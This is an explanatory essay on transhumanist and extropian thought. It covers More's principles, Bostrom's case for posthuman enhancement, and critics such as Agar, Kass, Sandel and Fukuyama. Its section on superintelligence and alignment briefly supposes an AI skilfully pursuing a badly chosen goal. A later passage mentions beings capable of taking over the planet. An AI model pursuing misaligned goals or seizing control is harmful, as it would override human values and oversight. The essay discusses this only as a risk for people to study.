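# Transhumanist and extropian arguments for human enhancement, and transhumanist responses to the risk from superintelligence

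## What transhumanism and extropianism are

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, limited intelligence and other basic human constraints. Max More, a British-born philosopher living in California, set out its first worked-out form, extropianism, around 1990 in a short list of principles that stress open-ended progress, self-direction and an open society. The warning that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity developed largely in the same circles, and transhumanists now disagree over whether to pause or stop the development of advanced AI.

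### Definitions

More gave the word "transhumanism" its present meaning in a 1990 essay, "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy". His definition covers philosophies of life that seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its present human form and limits through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting principles and values". He repeats this definition in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*.

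The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom later compiled *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003), a consensus document on which more than fifty people commented. He first defines transhumanism as a movement whose members believe it is possible and desirable to use reason to improve the human condition fundamentally. The movement chiefly aims to develop technologies that end ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities, and to make those technologies widely available. Bostrom also defines transhumanism as the academic study of the potential benefits and dangers of such technologies, and of the ethics of using them.

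Bostrom (1998) gave a shorter version in an email headed *Transhumanist Declaration*, recalling that he used to tell people "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". This combines a forecast about technology ("can") with a value judgement ("should"), and a critic could accept either one and reject the other. In *Defining "transhumanism", a new suggestion*, More offered a version without the value judgement, in which a transhumanist only has to think it possible to overcome human limits within the next couple of centuries.

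Enhancement raises a person's capacities above what is normal or healthy, while therapy cures disease or repairs damage. Glasses are therapy, but a drug that gave a healthy student a far better memory than anyone has now would be enhancement. Transhumanists want both and tend to see a continuum between them. Telepolis' *From Human to Posthuman* presents pacemakers, artificial joints and contact lenses as the first steps by which people take technology into themselves. The distinction matters most with ageing. Bostrom writes that everybody sees the point of curing particular diseases, but that seriously extending healthy life would also require slowing ageing itself or replacing aged cells and tissues. Since all humans age, a treatment that stopped ageing would go beyond what has ever been normal, even for healthy people.

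A posthuman is a being whose lifespan, intellect or emotional range far exceeds what any present human can reach. According to Bostrom, a biological person might become posthuman through many small augmentations, or a mind copied onto a computer might do so by improving itself further. A wholly synthetic artificial intelligence would also count, so a posthuman need never have been human. The term does not imply that ordinary humans have disappeared. Transhumans are at the stage between human and posthuman, and Bostrom elsewhere describes them as "moderately enhanced humans". A transhumanist is someone who supports transhumanism, whether or not they are enhanced.

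### From Julian Huxley to Humanity+

The hope behind transhumanism is much older than the word. In a book published posthumously in 1795, the Marquis de Condorcet asked whether the human lifespan might one day have no assignable limit. The word "transhumanism" seems to have come from the biologist Julian Huxley. The earliest use that Bostrom found for *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) was in Huxley's *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957). Huxley meant something milder than the later movement does: "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Max More expects people to become something that the word "human" no longer accurately describes. By his account, the modern movement coined the term independently, and Huxley's usage came to light only years later.

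Another forerunner was F. M. Esfandiary, a futurist who renamed himself FM-2030 and taught at the New School for Social Research in New York in the 1960s. He saw a transhuman as a "transitional human", whose signs included prostheses, frequent world travel, androgyny and the rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom notes that nobody ever explained why having a nose job and flying often should bring a person closer to posthumanity.

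The organised movement began in 1988, when More and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. Goertzel writes in *The Extropian Creed* that only 50 copies were printed. Bell had coined the word "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The two men then founded the Extropy Institute. Bostrom dates its founding to 1992, but Cordeiro, who was one of its directors, gives 1990 in *The Principles of Extropy*.

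Bostrom thinks the institute's mailing list may have mattered more than its conferences. More (1996) recalled in a message to the list that it started in August 1991. Its regulars included Robin Hanson, an economist who worked out what might follow if people could copy minds onto computers. Another was Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, who later wrote on the right to change one's own body. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer who had written a *Transhuman Manifesto* in 1983, became the institute's last president.

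The extropians had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed their mailing list, when McClellan profiled them for the London *Observer* in *The Tomorrow People* (1995). The subheading called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 partly to get away from that reputation. They wanted a movement that academics could respect and that people of any politics could join. By 2005 the association had some 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008 and became the movement's central organisation after the Extropy Institute closed.

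Its founding statement also dates from 1998. Twenty-two people, including More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Bostrom, drafted *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). They expected science and technology to affect humanity profoundly, and hoped to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to the Earth. The third point of the declaration's later wording concerns realistic scenarios that end in "the loss of most, or even all, of what we hold valuable". Bostrom had already written in a March 1998 draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, that it would be a tragedy if advanced technologies led to the extinction of intelligent life.

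### The Principles of Extropy

More published the first version of his principles in 1990 and kept revising them. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003), the version he still treats as current, defines extropy as the extent of a living or organisational system's "intelligence, functional order, vitality, and capacity and drive for improvement". He adds that the word is a metaphor and does not refer to a real force. The 2003 version has seven principles, up from five in the 1996 version.

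| Principle in 2003 | What it asks for | Counterpart in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual Progress | More intelligence and wisdom, an open-ended lifespan, and the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits to development | Boundless Expansion |
| Self-Transformation | Continual ethical, intellectual and physical self-improvement, with the help of technology | Self-Transformation |
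| Practical Optimism | Action on positive expectations, in place of blind faith or pessimism | Dynamic Optimism |
| Intelligent Technology | Technology as a means to better lives, never as an end in itself | Intelligent Technology |
| Open Society | Free communication and experiment, the rule of law, decentralised power | Spontaneous Order |
| Self-Direction | Independent thinking and personal responsibility, with equal respect for other people's | None |
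| Rational Thinking | Reason over faith, and a readiness to question any belief | None |

The main change is in the fifth row. The last two rows are only partly new, since the 1996 text already covered reason and personal autonomy under Self-Transformation.

Spontaneous order is order that nobody plans, such as the pattern of prices in a market. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) held that the free market embodies it. He also held that humanity was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" and toward a system in which autonomous agents share power and the economy coordinates their plans. The first ten books on his reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a defence of a stateless society. In the same period he told McClellan that private owners would look after the oceans and the air better than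 the public did.

More dropped the principle of Spontaneous Order in October 1998, after an argument on the mailing list. A member named J. Maxwell Legg had been defending an economy without money. More (1998) replied that markets of some form were usually the best arrangement for the time being, but that he no longer wanted to make them an essential part of the principles. He wrote that Legg's scheme would be perfectly compatible with the principles if it could be made to work, as would any economic order that preserved freedom, experimentation and improvement, but that a Stalinist transhumanism would not be. Ten days later, in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) announced that Open Society had replaced Spontaneous Order. The wording that readers know from 2003 therefore dates from 1998.

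In both the 1996 text and the 2003 revision, More claims that economies and societies are too complex for any group of experts to understand and direct. He also calls for resistance to anyone who would impose on others a judgement about which self-experiments are safe. By 2003 he had given up his commitment to one economic system, but he still distrusted central control. In both texts he approves of "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but immediately warns against timidity.

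### The movement's politics

Extropianism began as what Ben Goertzel called "libertarian transhumanism", a label that also appears in IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. Goertzel traces More's creed to Nietzsche and to Rand's hostility to the state. Its libertarianism may also have an older cause. Bostrom argues that after the eugenics programmes and totalitarian states of the twentieth century, many optimistic futurists had come to distrust social change directed from above, and they moved their hopes to science and technology.

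The 1998 revision is evidence only of More's own thinking, since he wrote every version, but it came in the year when others were opening the movement to people of different politics. Bostrom wrote in a draft that March that transhumanism "in itself is politically neutral", even though most transhumanists believe in individual freedom. The sociologist James Hughes, who became secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, went further and argued for a democratic transhumanism that adds economic equality and solidarity to the right to use the technology. The Declaration is even one of only two official position documents of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which prints it in *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration*.

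In the early 2010s, More thought that many and perhaps most transhumanists had been broadly libertarian through the 1990s, and that liberal democrats, some of whom call themselves "technoprogressive", had since become just as well recognised. Libertarian views were still far more common among transhumanists than in the general population. By his account, all of them support personal choice in using technology on oneself. This goes with what they call morphological freedom, the right to change one's own body and brain or to refuse such change.

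### Progress without a guarantee

More writes that transhumanism does not entail a belief that progress is inevitable, though critics often assume it does, or that the future will be free of dangers. He acknowledges that the technologies that could improve human nature could also do great harm, deliberately or by accident. In the 2003 text, he contrasts practical optimism with faith, which he defines as confidence that some outside force, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", will solve people's problems for them. He also rejects the charge that transhumanism is utopian, because an endless process of improvement has no perfect final state.

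The critics' reading has some basis, though. More's sentence about humanity evolving away from democracy sounds like a law of history, and Bostrom calls it "almost inevitable" that people will sooner or later have the option of becoming posthuman, provided civilisation continues to prosper. A hasty reader could miss that condition, and could also miss that having the option doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who bases detailed forecasts on exponential trends in computing, has probably done more than anyone to link transhumanism with prediction. More replies that no specific forecast is essential to the philosophy, which has a direction but no timetable.

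### Superintelligence, alignment, uploading and existential risk

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, including original science, sound judgement and dealing with others. He calls a human mind that ran a thousand times faster a weak superintelligence. A strong superintelligence would also be qualitatively smarter, and he argues that speeding up a dog's brain would never make it equal to a human's. Many transhumanists in 2003 expected superintelligence before 2050, and many hoped to become superintelligent themselves.

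For Bostrom, the most important question about superintelligence was how to make its arrival benefit people rather than harm them. The technical part of that question is now called alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct compatible with what people value. Perfect obedience or great capability does not make a machine aligned, since it might skillfully pursue a badly chosen goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent scholar who made an early attempt at alignment, first worked to bring superintelligence about and now wants its development stopped.

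Uploading means running a working copy of a particular brain on a computer. Bostrom describes three steps. The first is to scan the brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes. The second is to reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computer models of how each type of neuron behaves. The third is to run the whole structure on a powerful computer, where the resulting mind could live in a virtual world or control a robot body.

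According to More, most transhumanists accept some form of functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role. On this theory, a mind needs a physical medium, but the medium need not be biological. Transhumanists do not all agree that the original person would survive being uploaded.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Transhumanists count posthuman life as a large part of that potential. In their view, humanity could therefore suffer an existential catastrophe by permanently giving up enhancement, even if it survived.

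## The argument that life beyond human limits would be better

The main argument in favour of enhancement starts from things that almost everyone already wants:

1. Health, long life, understanding and a rich emotional life are good for the people who have them.
2. Human biology limits how much of each a person can have.
3. Nothing shows that these goods stop being good at the point where human biology stops supplying them.

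If all three premises hold, people have some reason to go beyond the limits, although danger, cost or unfairness could still outweigh that reason. Critics mostly dispute whether more health would still be valuable past the biological limit. Few deny that health is good or that biology limits it.

### The limits

*A Letter to Mother Nature* (More, 2009) presents human limits as a list of complaints addressed to nature. More first read the letter at a conference in Berkeley in August 1999. He thanks nature for language, foresight and an unusually long lifespan. He then objects that people age and die just as they begin to attain wisdom, that other animals got the sharpest senses, and that humans have limited memory, poor impulse control and xenophobic urges. He announces seven amendments to "the human constitution", under which people will end ageing, widen the range of their senses, and enlarge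 their working memory and intelligence. They will add a "metabrain" of sensors and processors that makes them more aware of their own emotions, take charge of their genes, reshape their motives and stop being purely biological.

This is a manifesto, and More spends little time defending it. Blackford (2021) supplies some of the missing biology in *Destiny and Desire*. Animals past a certain age contribute little to the next generation, so natural selection does not remove genes that harm them late in life. He writes that, on most scientific accounts, the decline of old age is a side effect of evolution, not an adaptation. If so, the limits did not evolve for anyone's benefit, and it would be a coincidence if they marked the point where life is best. But a limit that arose by accident can still protect something valuable, so More's complaints don't settle whether life beyond it would be better.

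### Bostrom's three capacities

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, tries to fill that gap by identifying three capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in body and mind. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as the ability to appreciate music or humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond appropriately to people and events. Someone who goes far beyond the human range in any one of these is posthuman, so a person who stayed as vigorous as a thirty-year-old for three centuries would qualify, even if they were otherwise ordinary.

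Bostrom argues that some possible posthuman lives would be very good for the people living them, and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched. He also sets aside whether enhancement is feasible, what it would cost and what it would do to society, so a reader who thinks the technology far too dangerous could still accept his argument.

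Bostrom has the most evidence on healthspan. Economists estimate how much people value survival from the extra pay they demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept $700 a year for an added 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they accept $7 million for one expected death, which is about the median he cites for American workers in their prime. People sound less keen when a pollster asks how long they want to live. In one survey, only 27% wanted to reach 100 or more, given what they expected old age to be like. But 64% said that living to 100 would be worth eating carefully, exercising regularly and avoiding cigarettes, alcohol and stress.

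Bostrom suspects that people used the first question to show that they had come to terms with dying, and treated the second as a practical choice. Another possible explanation is that the first question reminded people of what old age is like, while the second described a healthy way of life and may have led them to picture a healthy centenarian. Either way, the low figure is poor evidence that people would refuse extra years in good health.

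The very old value staying alive more than younger people expect. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. Bostrom thinks that old people are the best judges of whether life at their age is worth having, just as people with paraplegia are better judges of their own lives than able-bodied people are. He concedes that an irrational fear of death might distort their judgement. The study also can't show whether people would still want more life at 290, since nobody has lived that long.

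The difficulty with cognition is that everyone might want to be slightly cleverer without anyone wanting to be vastly cleverer. Bostrom replies that unusually gifted people seem at least as eager to improve their gifts as other people are to improve theirs. A hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but fine musicians don't seem to care less than weak ones about playing better. To remove the influence of fame and money, he imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books, instruments and paints, and guesses that the most talented would still work hardest at their talents. If improvement stays rewarding up to the top of the human range, he finds it implausible that it would stop being rewarding just beyond.

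This is the closest he comes to arguing directly for the disputed premise, and he says it rests on anecdotes and personal observation. He also notes that the causation might run the other way, since people may become fine musicians because they cared unusually about music from the start. So he has shown only that a critic who thinks the value runs out at some point needs to explain why it would run out there.

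He is least sure about emotion, because it is hard to say what would count as an improvement beyond curing illness. He points out that a child cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Adults may be just as unable to understand the appeal of feelings that their brains cannot yet produce. He also asks the reader to imagine a 170th birthday in perfect health, with new art forms to work in and music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak".

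### The unexplored space of ways of being

Another of Bostrom's arguments does not depend on evidence about what people want. Far more lives are open to someone with posthuman capacities than to someone with human ones, since a longer-lived and more capable being could follow more courses of life, think more thoughts and feel more emotions. Bostrom asks why anyone should suppose that the lives open to humans already include all the best ones. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and tells the others that so much land probably holds something of great value.

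The idea goes back to Bostrom's earlier essay "Transhumanist Values", which made the chance to explore the posthuman realm the core transhumanist value. The essay argued that humans may be unable to understand what posthuman life is like, just as chimpanzees cannot understand what it is like to be human. He draws on a theory of value associated with the philosopher David Lewis to explain how something a person cannot imagine could still be good by that person's own standards. On this theory, something is valuable for a person if they would value it once they were perfectly rational, perfectly informed and perfectly acquainted with it. For example, a child who will one day love opera has a reason, in this sense, to hear some.

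A larger space of possible lives probably does contain some that are better than the best human ones, but by the same reasoning it also contains worse ones. Its size therefore gives us a reason to explore it but very little guidance about which life to choose. The tribe can also send a scout who comes back and reports, while someone who has greatly altered their own mind may be unable to change back, or may no longer want to.

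### Getting used to death

Most people do not feel that they are missing several centuries of life. Bostrom (2002) offers an explanation in *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*. A dragon demands ten thousand people every evening, and as it grows over the centuries, its demand rises to a hundred thousand. The king sends it the old, who in this world are as healthy as the young. He builds a railway to carry them, and feeding the dragon comes to consume a seventh of the economy. Priests promise an afterlife, and orators say that being eaten is part of what it means to be human. When engineers find a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, the king's adviser on morality objects that the finitude of life is a blessing. Then a small boy says that he wants his granny back, and public opinion turns against the dragon.

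The missile takes twelve years to build and is ready a week before the planned launch. Firing it early would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back four years. The king orders another round of checks. After the missile kills the dragon, he asks why they started so late.

Bostrom argues by analogy that real people have compelling reasons to end ageing, just as the people in the story have compelling reasons to kill the dragon. He wants to extend healthy life, and says that extra years of sickness would be pointless. By his count, a one-year delay in ending ageing would mean more deaths than Canada has people. Some transhumanists now count the lives lost to delays in AI in a similar way.

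The fable works best as a challenge to using people's acceptance of ageing as evidence. If people would also have accepted the dragon, their acceptance of ageing is weak evidence about whether ageing is bad. The objection is that their judgement may reflect what psychologists call status quo bias. This does not prove that ageing is bad, though, just as people's having got used to needing sleep does not show that needing sleep is bad.

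The analogy also leaves out one difficulty. Killing the dragon leaves the survivors as they were, whereas ending ageing would change when people have children, how long they stay married and when they retire. Bostrom recognizes this and has the king announce some "reorganization" at the end, but the story stops before anyone has to do it. Critics of life extension tend to start with these changes.

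### Boredom

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that even a perfectly healthy life would go bad if it lasted long enough. His essay "The Makropulos Case" uses an example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has reached the age of 342 by taking an elixir of life, but everything has become joyless to her, so she refuses the next dose and dies. A hostile reply in Cryonics (1991), a magazine about preserving people at low temperatures, acknowledges that Williams granted that death is an evil. He still thought people should be glad that they die.

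Williams based his argument on a distinction between two kinds of desire. Some desires matter only if a person will be alive, such as the wish not to have toothache tomorrow. Others, which he called categorical desires, give a person a reason to go on living, such as the wish to finish a book or to see a daughter grow up. If a person's character stays the same, they will eventually have done everything that makes sense to someone of that character, and their categorical desires will run out. If their character keeps changing, they may find new ones, but it becomes doubtful whether the later person's satisfactions fulfil anything the earlier person hoped for.

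Critics often object that Williams demands more of an immortal life than anyone demands of a mortal one. The philosopher Gorman reads Williams's argument in a way that avoids this objection, but finds that the argument still supports only a weaker conclusion: some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but no one has good reason to bet on being one of them.

Transhumanists can accept Williams's argument against immortality without committing anyone to living forever. Bostrom notes that people could live much longer in good health and still be able to die at any age they choose, and More wrote in his first amendment that people will each decide how long to live. Ending ageing would not make anyone immortal, since people would still die in accidents. Elina Makropulos, Williams's example, could also choose to die, and did so after some three hundred extra years.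 If Williams is right, a life can stay worth living for only so long, but he gives no reason to think that the limit is near eighty years.

The option to stop has a drawback, because a person who is tired of life but afraid of death would have to decide when to die, a decision that ageing now spares them. Nor does the option make the extra centuries good. Bostrom accepts that a very long life would become static or repetitive unless the mind kept growing. He argues that the three capacities support one another, because long life is worth more to someone who can keep finding new things to understand and who takes pleasure in them. More adds that transhumanists want to enlarge the surroundings as well as the person, by settling space and building rich virtual worlds. Elina Makropulos had a longer life without any of these other changes. But the more a person grows, the more pressing Williams's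 other worry becomes, that the one who enjoys the later centuries will be somebody else.

### Whether the enhanced person is the same person

Bostrom compares an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, with the composer Joseph Haydn. Suppose Haydn had the better life, even by Bloggs's own standards. Turning Bloggs into Haydn would still do Bloggs no good if it wiped out his memories, aims and personality, because Bloggs would not be there to enjoy the new life. If becoming posthuman were like that, posthuman lives could be wonderful, yet no human would have a selfish reason to want one.

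Life extension seems easy to reconcile with remaining the same person. Bostrom writes that if doctors stopped his cells ageing overnight, he might worry about the treatment going wrong, but he would have no reason to fear that its success would end his existence. The philosopher Walter Glannon thinks the problem would arise later, because people have a stake in their own future only as far as memories and plans connect them to it, and those connections could not span 200 years or so. Bostrom answers that he can easily think of projects that would take him centuries, that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that better memory would remove much of the problem. He also objects that Glannon's standard would wrongly imply that growing up is bad for a child, since adults do not remember being small children and small children make no plans for middle age.

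Radical changes to intellect or emotion are harder to judge. Bostrom thinks a person would most clearly survive them if they added new capacities without replacing old ones and came gradually, in steps the person freely chose. It would also help if the person could still use their former abilities, kept their memories, relationships and many of their basic desires, and could fit the change into their life story. He does not think every condition must hold, since nobody applies so strict a test to emigration or religious conversion.

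Even if a person changes so gradually that each year's self closely resembles the last, nothing of their original outlook may remain after five hundred years. Bostrom replies by again comparing becoming posthuman to growing up. If identity is defined loosely enough that an infant survives into adulthood, a person could also survive becoming posthuman. If it is defined so strictly that neither survives, then losing one's identity cannot be much of a misfortune, since it happens to everyone.

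That is a good reply to anyone who thinks such a loss is always a disaster, but a weaker one to an adult who has a marriage, a cause and settled convictions, since an infant has none of these to lose. Bostrom concedes part of this. He accepts that if Mr Bloggs is devoted above all to Mrs Bloggs, and she cannot bear the thought of his becoming posthuman, the change could be bad for him overall. But he thinks such cases are unusual, and that most people could keep their commitments, and keep many of them better, with greater abilities.

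Uploading is the hardest case, since no part of the old body has to survive. Transhumanists appeal to functionalism, which allows a mind to run on something other than a brain. Suppose surgeons replaced someone's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. The patient would go on talking and remembering, and it would be hard to name the neuron whose replacement killed them. But a scanner might make a copy and leave the original alive, and the two could hardly both be the original person. Functionalism explains why the copy would have a mind, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the copy would be the original person.

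In *Humanity's End*, the ethicist Nicholas Agar warns that the most dramatic means of raising people's intellectual powers could kill them. Someone who lets a scanner destroy their brain in order to upload their mind will survive only if the theories of mind and identity behind uploading are correct. Taking an anti-ageing drug doesn't depend on those theories, so this danger is a reason to avoid uploading but doesn't weaken the rest of the case for enhancement.

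### Agar's case for stopping at moderate enhancement

Bronstein (2010) recalls in *Book review* that Agar had earlier defended parents who want to enhance their future children, so long as the enhancements enriched the children's life plans and did not constrain them. Agar supports moderate enhancement, up to or near the best that humans can now manage, but opposes radical enhancement, which Agar (2010), in *Thoughts about our species' future*, defines as raising human attributes to levels far beyond what is currently possible for human beings. In Blackford's account, he measures those limits by Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years.

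He draws the line there because he thinks value depends on species. Experiences and ways of living that humans properly value may have no value for a different kind of being, and vice versa. If so, more of a good thing can take a person past the range in which it was good for them, contrary to the premise that value continues past the limit.

Bostrom discusses a similar view, on which a clover would gain nothing by turning into a rhododendron, since a thriving clover already does as well as a plant of its kind can. He replies that people have another sort of interest, which depends partly on what they care about or would care about. A human has reason to sleep, but that is no reason to refuse to become someone who does not need sleep.

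Blackford also disputes the idea of species-relative value. He doubts that humans share many values beyond the survival of their societies, love of kin and some empathy for others. If they do share more, those values may well include rich experience and the power to act on the world, which would favour enhancement. They may also include impatience with human limits, and they need not include remaining human. The philosopher Niko Kolodny made a related point against Samuel Scheffler, who thinks that people should embrace their mortality. Kolodny argued that someone might prefer an endless life even if it would not be a human life.

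Agar's more specific warnings do not depend on his theory of value, and Blackford thinks they matter more to Agar's case. Agar fears that people who could live for many centuries would become more afraid of death and lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love. The first fear has some logic, because a person with nine hundred healthy years ahead loses more by dying in a car crash than a person with forty. But twenty-year-olds have far more years to lose than seventy-year-olds, and they are not generally more cautious. The second fear is harder to dismiss. Nobody knows whether a marriage or a political loyalty could last three hundred years, and if it could not, people would have given up something they value now for something they cannot yet assess.

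Bostrom is more hopeful about what would survive enhancement. He writes that someone who has learnt to enjoy Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs, and that a person for whom old challenges have become trivial can find harder ones. That may be true of music, but it is less obviously true of friendships with people who have not changed. Even in his own sketch of the early stages, the newly enhanced person stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends and makes new friends.

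The objection that troubles Blackford most is that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judged it. An enhanced person who was delighted with the result might be much better off, or might only have acquired tastes that suited it. This weakens Bostrom's appeal to the best judges, because the only people fully acquainted with posthuman life would be those whose values it had already reshaped. Blackford thinks people probably have no alternative to deciding by their current values. Those values include some openness to change, which is how people choose parenthood or a new career, but he doubts that this is enough for a change so large and unprecedented. He therefore sees some reason to proceed incrementally, even for those who would welcome radical enhancement.

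## Objections from human nature and the reversal test

Agar worried that radical enhancement could be bad for the person who went through it. Leon Kass, Michael Sandel and Francis Fukuyama go further, arguing that human nature deserves protection, so altering it could be wrong even if the treatment were safe and everyone who took it were pleased with the result. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, calls such critics bioconservatives. More writes that transhumanists, by contrast, do not regard human nature as having "any claim on our allegiance", because it is just one point along an evolutionary path.

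### Kass on repugnance and dignity

Kass, a physician and biochemist who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, defended disgust as a moral guide in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an essay against human cloning (Kass, 1998). He grants that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that nobody can fully put into words. To him, no argument seems adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest, even with consent, or of eating human flesh. Someone who objected to incest only because of the genetic risks of inbreeding would seem to have missed what is wrong with it. Kass concludes that the burden of proof falls on anyone who dismisses a widespread revulsion as timidity or superstition.

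His examples show that a moral belief can be sound before anyone has a theory to support it, but not how to tell wise revulsion from the kind that people were right to get over. They also fit cloning better than enhancement, since few people shudder at a better memory. Kass seems to see the difficulty. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, a lecture he published in The New Atlantis in 2003, he admits that it will be hard to say what is wrong with such enhancements if we consider one person at a time, and he looks for reasons to object to them.

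He first sets aside safety, fairness and coercion, which he considers real problems but not the central one. He thinks that if enhancement dehumanises people, complaining that the poor won't get any is like complaining about small portions of contaminated food.

One of Kass's main arguments concerns how people gain their abilities. Someone who overcomes a fear by facing frightening things can see how their actions changed them. Someone changed by a drug plays no part in the change and can't make sense of it from the inside. So a drug that removed fear would not make anyone brave, and Kass doubts that loading a physics textbook into someone's brain with a chip would mean they knew physics. He thinks that people flourish by using their own powers well, and that they cannot fully own an achievement they got from a device.

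This is a good argument against shortcuts to an achievement, but much of what transhumanists want is a greater capacity to achieve things. A person with a better memory still has to read the textbook. Kass concedes this for milder cases. He would not call it cheating if a drug steadied a neurosurgeon's hand, and he accepts that someone who stays alert on Ritalin or coffee may still be doing the learning. The argument is stronger against mood drugs, which could make a person feel as though a loved one had just arrived when nobody had.

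Kass also fears that trying to turn a man into more than a man might dehumanise him, as turning him into a cockroach would. He expects enhancement to end in something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where, in the Claremont Review of Books' summary of his argument, people perfect their bodies but end up with "flattened souls".

Bostrom replies that Huxley's characters are not posthuman. They live no longer than we do, most of them have engineered mental disabilities, and their rulers condition them not to want independence. He therefore reads the novel as a warning against letting governments control these technologies. This reply addresses the novel better than it addresses Kass's fear, because free people might also gradually choose contentment through medication over effort. Bostrom answers that some people already lead unworthy lives, and that education and persuasion are better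 remedies than a ban.

### Sandel on gifts and Fukuyama on equal rights

Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to the attitude behind enhancement. In a paper for Kass's council, which Kass quotes in The New Atlantis, he called it "hyper-agency", an ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our desires. People who see life as a gift recognise that their talents are not wholly their own doing and that not everything in the world is open to any use they like. Sandel calls this partly a religious sensibility, but he thinks its appeal reaches beyond religion. It is easiest to share when one thinks of parents, who might find it harder to accept a child as they find it if they had ordered its traits in advance. (Jürgen Habermas worries about what such choices would do to the child's own freedom.)

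Kass himself identifies the main weakness in this argument. Smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease are also among nature's gifts, so people cannot decide which gifts to keep through gratitude alone. He concludes that we can take guidance from human nature only if particular parts of it, such as natural procreation or the life cycle with its rise and decline, are good in themselves. Bostrom makes the same point against Kass, noting that murder, rape and racism also have roots in human nature. If Kass has to show that decline in old age is good, the fact that it is natural adds very little to his case.

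Fukuyama's argument is political. People differ enormously in strength, intelligence and character, yet a liberal democracy gives them the same basic rights. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that all humans share an essential quality, "Factor X", which is unique to them and entitles them to a higher moral status than the rest of the natural world. If some people changed themselves so much that they no longer shared it, or claimed to have something better, the others could no longer appeal to a common humanity when demanding equal treatment. As Bostrom reads him, Fukuyama fears that infants, people with mental disabilities or unenhanced people in general would lose some of the status they now have.

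### Dignity for posthumans

Bostrom thinks the debate conflates two meanings of "dignity". It can mean moral status, in particular an inalienable right to a basic level of respect, or it can mean excellence and worthiness, which people have to very different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have dignity in both senses and might reach greater moral excellence than any human.

Bostrom thinks Fukuyama's fear rests on the assumption that respect is in fixed supply, so that giving some to new kinds of being would take it away from others. But Western societies have already extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people, and he sees no reason why they could not extend it again.

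The precedent is weaker than it looks, because campaigners for those groups could argue that the people they spoke for had the same capacities as everyone else, while posthumans would by definition have far greater ones. Bostrom also says that dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its ancestry, so posthumans might argue that they deserve more of it. A transhumanist can answer that everyone who can reason, suffer and make plans has full moral status, and that greater abilities earn no extra rights. Most people already think this way about the gifted. But Fukuyama could still ask what would stop posthumans from raising the threshold for full moral status.

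The legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi wanted the law to treat inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity, because they expected posthumans and ordinary humans to try to enslave or kill one another. Bostrom answers that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could already gang up on the shortest tenth, and that laws and institutions prevent such attacks. He also expects a continuous range of differently modified people, who would not divide clearly into two sides. He makes an exception for beings so capable that one or a few of them could take over the planet. He writes that anyone who wanted to launch a superintelligence should have to make a strong case that doing so would be safer than the alternative.

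### The reversal test

Many critics also argue that enhancement would have bad consequences, for example that cleverer people would get bored sooner or invent worse weapons. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much of this criticism comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with reliable service, about 60% chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with unreliable service, 58% chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% preferred the first group's service.

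To find out whether the same bias affects judgements about enhancement, Bostrom and Ord propose the following steps:

1. Take a trait, such as intelligence, that a critic says it would be bad to raise.
2. Ask the critic whether it would be good to lower it.
3. If the critic says that lowering it would also be bad, ask why the present level is better than the levels just above and just below it.
4. If the critic has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

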